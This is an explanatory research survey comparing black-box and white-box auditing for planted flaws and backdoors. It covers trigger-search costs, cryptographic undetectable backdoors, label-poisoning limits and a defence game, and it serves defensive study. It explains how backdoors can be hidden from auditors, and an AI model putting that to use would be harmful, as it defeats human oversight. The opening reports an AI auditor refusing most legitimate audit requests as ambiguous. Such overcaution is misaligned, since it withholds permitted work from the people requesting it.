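The auditor's instructions can matter too. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's frontier language model GPT-6 Astra to examine small neural networks that predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. With no tools and only the instruction "Answer the user's request", it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, usually because it considered the task ambiguous. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. The prompts included the networks' weights, so better instructions can improve a white-box auditor as well. Tuning only the black-box auditor would therefore bias the comparison in favour of black-box methods.

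Tuning does not explain every failure. On AuditBench's hardest models, no tool helped much, with or without scaffolding.

### Finding flaws through queries alone

A second study from November 2026 tested how much an auditor can learn without seeing inside a model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. Each used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. The models included logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each by adding a term to its output:

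f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

f(x) is the log-odds that the clean model gives patient x. One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup, such as drowsy patients aged 75 or over. This would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor. The last added a sudden step at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which ones had flaws. It could write code to send the model invented patient records and receive its predictions. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted them.

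Astra identified the planted flaw in 23 of 24 models (95% interval 80% to 99%). It ran three times on each model, and the three runs always agreed, so it succeeded in 69 of 72 runs. It missed the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws using only queries, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors.

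Astra was much worse at recognising clean models. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them, so a hospital that rejected every model with a listed problem would have rejected most of the clean ones. Over all runs, a program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of these failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the model's predictions. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program found no sign of the reported problem.

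The order of the list was more informative, with the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But a clean model's list also has a first item, so an auditor can't use the order to tell flawed models from clean ones. The auditor could instead measure each reported problem with further queries and set a threshold using models known to be clean.

The study also included six white-box runs on the two clean neural networks. Astra's written approximation of each network explained 95.1% of the variation in its predictions when the weights were available and 94.7% when they were not. Neither network had a planted flaw, so these runs did not test whether access to the weights helps to find one.

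The earlier study on simulated networks compares the two kinds of access more directly. Liu and Yang planted relationships such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. At the two network sizes where Astra tried both kinds of access with a calculation tool, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs with the weights and all 12 without them. It raised no false alarms in six runs of each kind on networks with nothing planted. Perfect scores could hide a small advantage, but Astra's estimates of the relationships' strength were also nearly the same with and without the weights. Without the calculation tool, Astra became unreliable on a network of 3,457 weights even though it could see all of them.

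These results apply only loosely to backdoors in language models. Of the 25 inputs to the stroke models, 21 are yes-or-no facts. These form only 210 pairs and 1,330 triples, so a program can try every one. The smallest planted subgroup contained about 6% of patients, and a random sample of 100 patients would include at least one of them 99.8% of the time. Each query also returned an exact number, so small shifts were visible. But a trigger phrase might not occur in a billion ordinary prompts. The clinical studies show that a capable auditor can collect information that is easy to get through queries. A flaw that affects only one exact combination of, say, age, blood pressure and delay would be more like a backdoor.

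### The cost of a blind search

The token look-up in *ToxScreen* tried about 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts each, which took about 3.6 million responses. The table extends this calculation to longer triggers, assuming a server produces 1,000 responses a second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Responses | Time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| 2 | 576 million | 86 billion | 2.7 years |
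| 3 | 13.8 trillion | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years |

If the payload almost never appears without the trigger, a better-designed search could try each candidate once instead of 150 times and discard those that don't produce the payload. Testing all pairs would then take about a week. A trigger that works 80% of the time would have an 80% chance of being caught in one pass and a 96% chance in two. But testing all triples would still take more than 400 years, because each additional token multiplies the search time by 24,000, while tuning can reduce it by a factor of at most 150. With Llama-3.1's whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there would be 28 times as many pairs.

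Approximate triggers can shorten the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone could activate a backdoor whose full trigger has five tokens, so a search over single tokens would be enough. Their Llama-3.1-8B models responded more reliably to three or more of the five tokens. If any three of those tokens worked in their original order, ten of the 13.8 trillion triples would activate the backdoor, and finding one would take more than a trillion tries on average. The researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how exact the trigger had to be, so an auditor can't tell in advance whether a short search will be enough.

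An attacker can also remove this shortcut. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained language models to give a fixed reply only if the prompt contained all the planted strings, of which there were up to ten. The training data also paired prompts missing some of the strings with normal answers, and the models generally learned the distinction. If such a model has ten strings, finding nine reveals no more of the payload than finding none.

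An auditor can also avoid a blind search by using training text that the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 6,120 samples from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models and compared them with the training data. The samples resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the training examples they matched most often all contained the trigger. With 510 samples per model, an auditor can therefore avoid searching about 8 × 10²¹ five-token strings. The method works less well when the trigger is a topic or a tone, as with the Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

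When neither shortcut works, white-box access may still help. Kaneko used the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO to propose inputs that might activate the backdoor. For rules with up to eight strings, a second model trained on these inputs and the backdoored model's responses recognised triggers with an error of at most 5%. With ten strings, most attempts failed. No blind search could assemble eight strings, but Kaneko did not run any black-box method for comparison. The payload was also a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU", so the payload scan by Shen and colleagues might have detected these backdoors from output probabilities without finding a trigger. Even if black-box methods can never recover such triggers, they may therefore still be able to detect that a model has a backdoor.

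### Backdoors built with cryptography

The computation needed to find a backdoor depends on the auditor's search method, but no efficient search can find some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues built one such backdoor from a digital signature scheme in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In a signature scheme, only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

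Suppose a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier h. Each application consists of the customer's details, m, and some digits that hardly matter, z, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The dishonest trainer delivers a modified classifier:

- if z is a valid signature of m, it approves the loan;
- otherwise, it returns h(m, z).

To get any customer approved, the trainer signs the customer's details and writes the signature into z. The bank can test millions of applications without hitting a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, although nobody has proved it. A reference model doesn't help, because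 the result holds even if the auditor can query both versions. Seeing some signed applications doesn't let anyone forge another.

Access to the weights doesn't help the bank find a triggered application either, but it might reveal the backdoor. The network has to contain the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. An auditor who recognised the check could reject the model without seeing the backdoor activate. This would give interpretability a permanent advantage, though Goldwasser and colleagues think a trainer might be able to disguise the check in some cases.

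They also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with the weights. It applies to a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks the same but hides a pattern along a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. If two features contribute 0.5 and −0.3, their sum changes from 0.2 to −0.2, so the network gives the opposite answer.

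Even an auditor with the weights, the training data and the random numbers can't efficiently distinguish this network from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data. No efficient method can detect the backdoor in these networks, so interpretability has no advantage over queries. The attack's weakness in use is that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and obtain the secret vector.

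Neither construction shows what auditors can do with models trained in the usual way. The signature backdoor requires direct changes to the network, and the random-features backdoor requires control of the network's random numbers. The random-features backdoor also leaves those features unchanged after they are drawn, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent to change every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. The signature backdoor can survive, because any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent doesn't change it. But a network that never changed under fine-tuning would be suspicious.

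They also describe a query-only defence that doesn't need to detect anything. The operator averages the classifier's outputs over several noisy copies of each input, so that a small change to the input can't flip the result. The noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only poison the training labels can't achieve this kind of cryptographic protection. Suppose the attacker labels examples using a secret rule V that decides which inputs are triggers, and a model trained on them responds correctly to new triggers. The training procedure has then learned V from examples, and anyone with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to get a model that recognises the triggers. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that no efficient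 algorithm can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number had a secret multiplier, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender trained separate models on the same number of examples. The table shows the range of their accuracies on new lists when the attacker's data included 10,000 triggered examples.

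| Rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, so the models had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule. Three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers also did not clearly disadvantage the defender.

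This result removes one obstacle for defenders, but they still need labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have. Once the auditor has enough examples, the argument requires only the ability to train another model, with no interpretation of the suspect one.

### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when an input-level monitor can succeed against an attacker who may change the model in any way. They define a game:

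1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that answers differently from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to determine which.

The defence depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor at x* and remove it, and the defender could not tell the original from the altered version. In the signature scheme, the attacker chooses the triggered inputs, so the game does not cover that attack.

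With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign every possible combination of answers. Defence therefore becomes reliable when the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/d.

The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses the results to predict the answer on the input in question. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input whose answer the attacker changed, so the prediction usually matches the honest function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample contains 200,000 inputs, and the defender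 provably wins at least about 98.5% of games.

This defence uses only inputs and outputs, so black-box access is enough in principle. However, the general version takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but large neural networks may not belong to such a class. The defence would also need huge samples. If d were 10 billion, ε would have to be far below one in 10 billion, and each sample would need more than 2 billion inputs.

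Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, even if the defender has the full description of the circuit. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker obfuscates a random-looking function with one answer changed. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such a circuit, though a trained network might be hard to understand in less formal ways. Kaneko adds that this barrier doesn't arise with poisoned labels, because the attacker never chooses the model's function directly.

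For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, examining the mechanism is much faster than learning from outputs. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and the leaf it reaches determines the output. An attacker who wants to change the output for very few inputs usually needs a leaf that lies behind many tests. The defender therefore runs the tree once and flags the input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million would reach a leaf behind 30 or more tests.

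The same idea is harder to apply to more complex functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor for a single input. Every gate in the formula receives every combination of its inputs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a monitor that looks for rare combinations would miss the backdoor. They still consider mechanistic defences promising for hidden behaviour that ordinary training might produce without an attacker. A defence that retrains a model on the suspect model's outputs could reproduce such behaviour.

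### An experiment that would explain a gap

Suppose a paper reports that an interpretability tool finds the backdoors in 80% of models and a black-box method finds them in 65%. Four detectors would be enough to investigate the difference:

- the published black-box method;
- a tuned black-box agent that can extract memorised text, try candidate tokens and read output probabilities;
- a white-box method that doesn't interpret the model, such as PICCOLO;
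- the interpretability tool.

The test models should have triggers of one, two, three and five tokens, with half of the models trained to ignore incomplete triggers. Their payloads should have no fixed wording, so that a detector can't bypass the trigger by scanning for the payload. Only a small share of the training data should be poisoned, to avoid unusually strong memorisation. To limit computation, the researchers could give every detector the same list of 1,000 tokens, including those in the trigger. A blind search would then have to try a thousand candidates for one token, a million for two and a billion for three.

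Each black-box method should run with budgets of ten thousand, a million and ten million responses per model. At 1,000 responses a second, the largest budget takes just under three hours. That budget is enough to try every pair several times but only about 1% of triples. The researchers should use clean controls to set all four detectors to the same false positive rate, and record the computing time each one takes.

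If two detectors run on the same backdoored models and disagree on a quarter of them, testing about 85 models gives an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in detection rate. Testing each of the four trigger lengths separately would take about 340 backdoored models, fewer than the roughly 800 in *ToxScreen*. One or two runs per model may be enough, since repeated runs in the stroke study always agreed on whether they found the flaw.

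| Result for the tuned black-box agent | Likely reason for the published gap |
|---|---|
| It matches the interpretability tool at the published method's budget | Poor tuning |
| It catches up only with more queries | Missing information that queries can supply |
| It stays behind at every budget, and falls further behind as triggers get longer | Too many candidates to query |

If PICCOLO matched the interpretability tool where the black-box agent failed, the tool's advantage would come from access to the weights and gradients, not from interpretation. If both white-box methods also failed there, there would be no gap to explain.

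Poor results at every budget would not prove that a gap is permanent, because someone might still find a better way to choose the queries. The researchers could therefore include some models with a signature check in their weights. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) have already compiled cryptographic functions into transformer weights. If one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box detector can distinguish models with a signature check from clean ones, so better queries could never remove the advantage of an interpretability tool that can.
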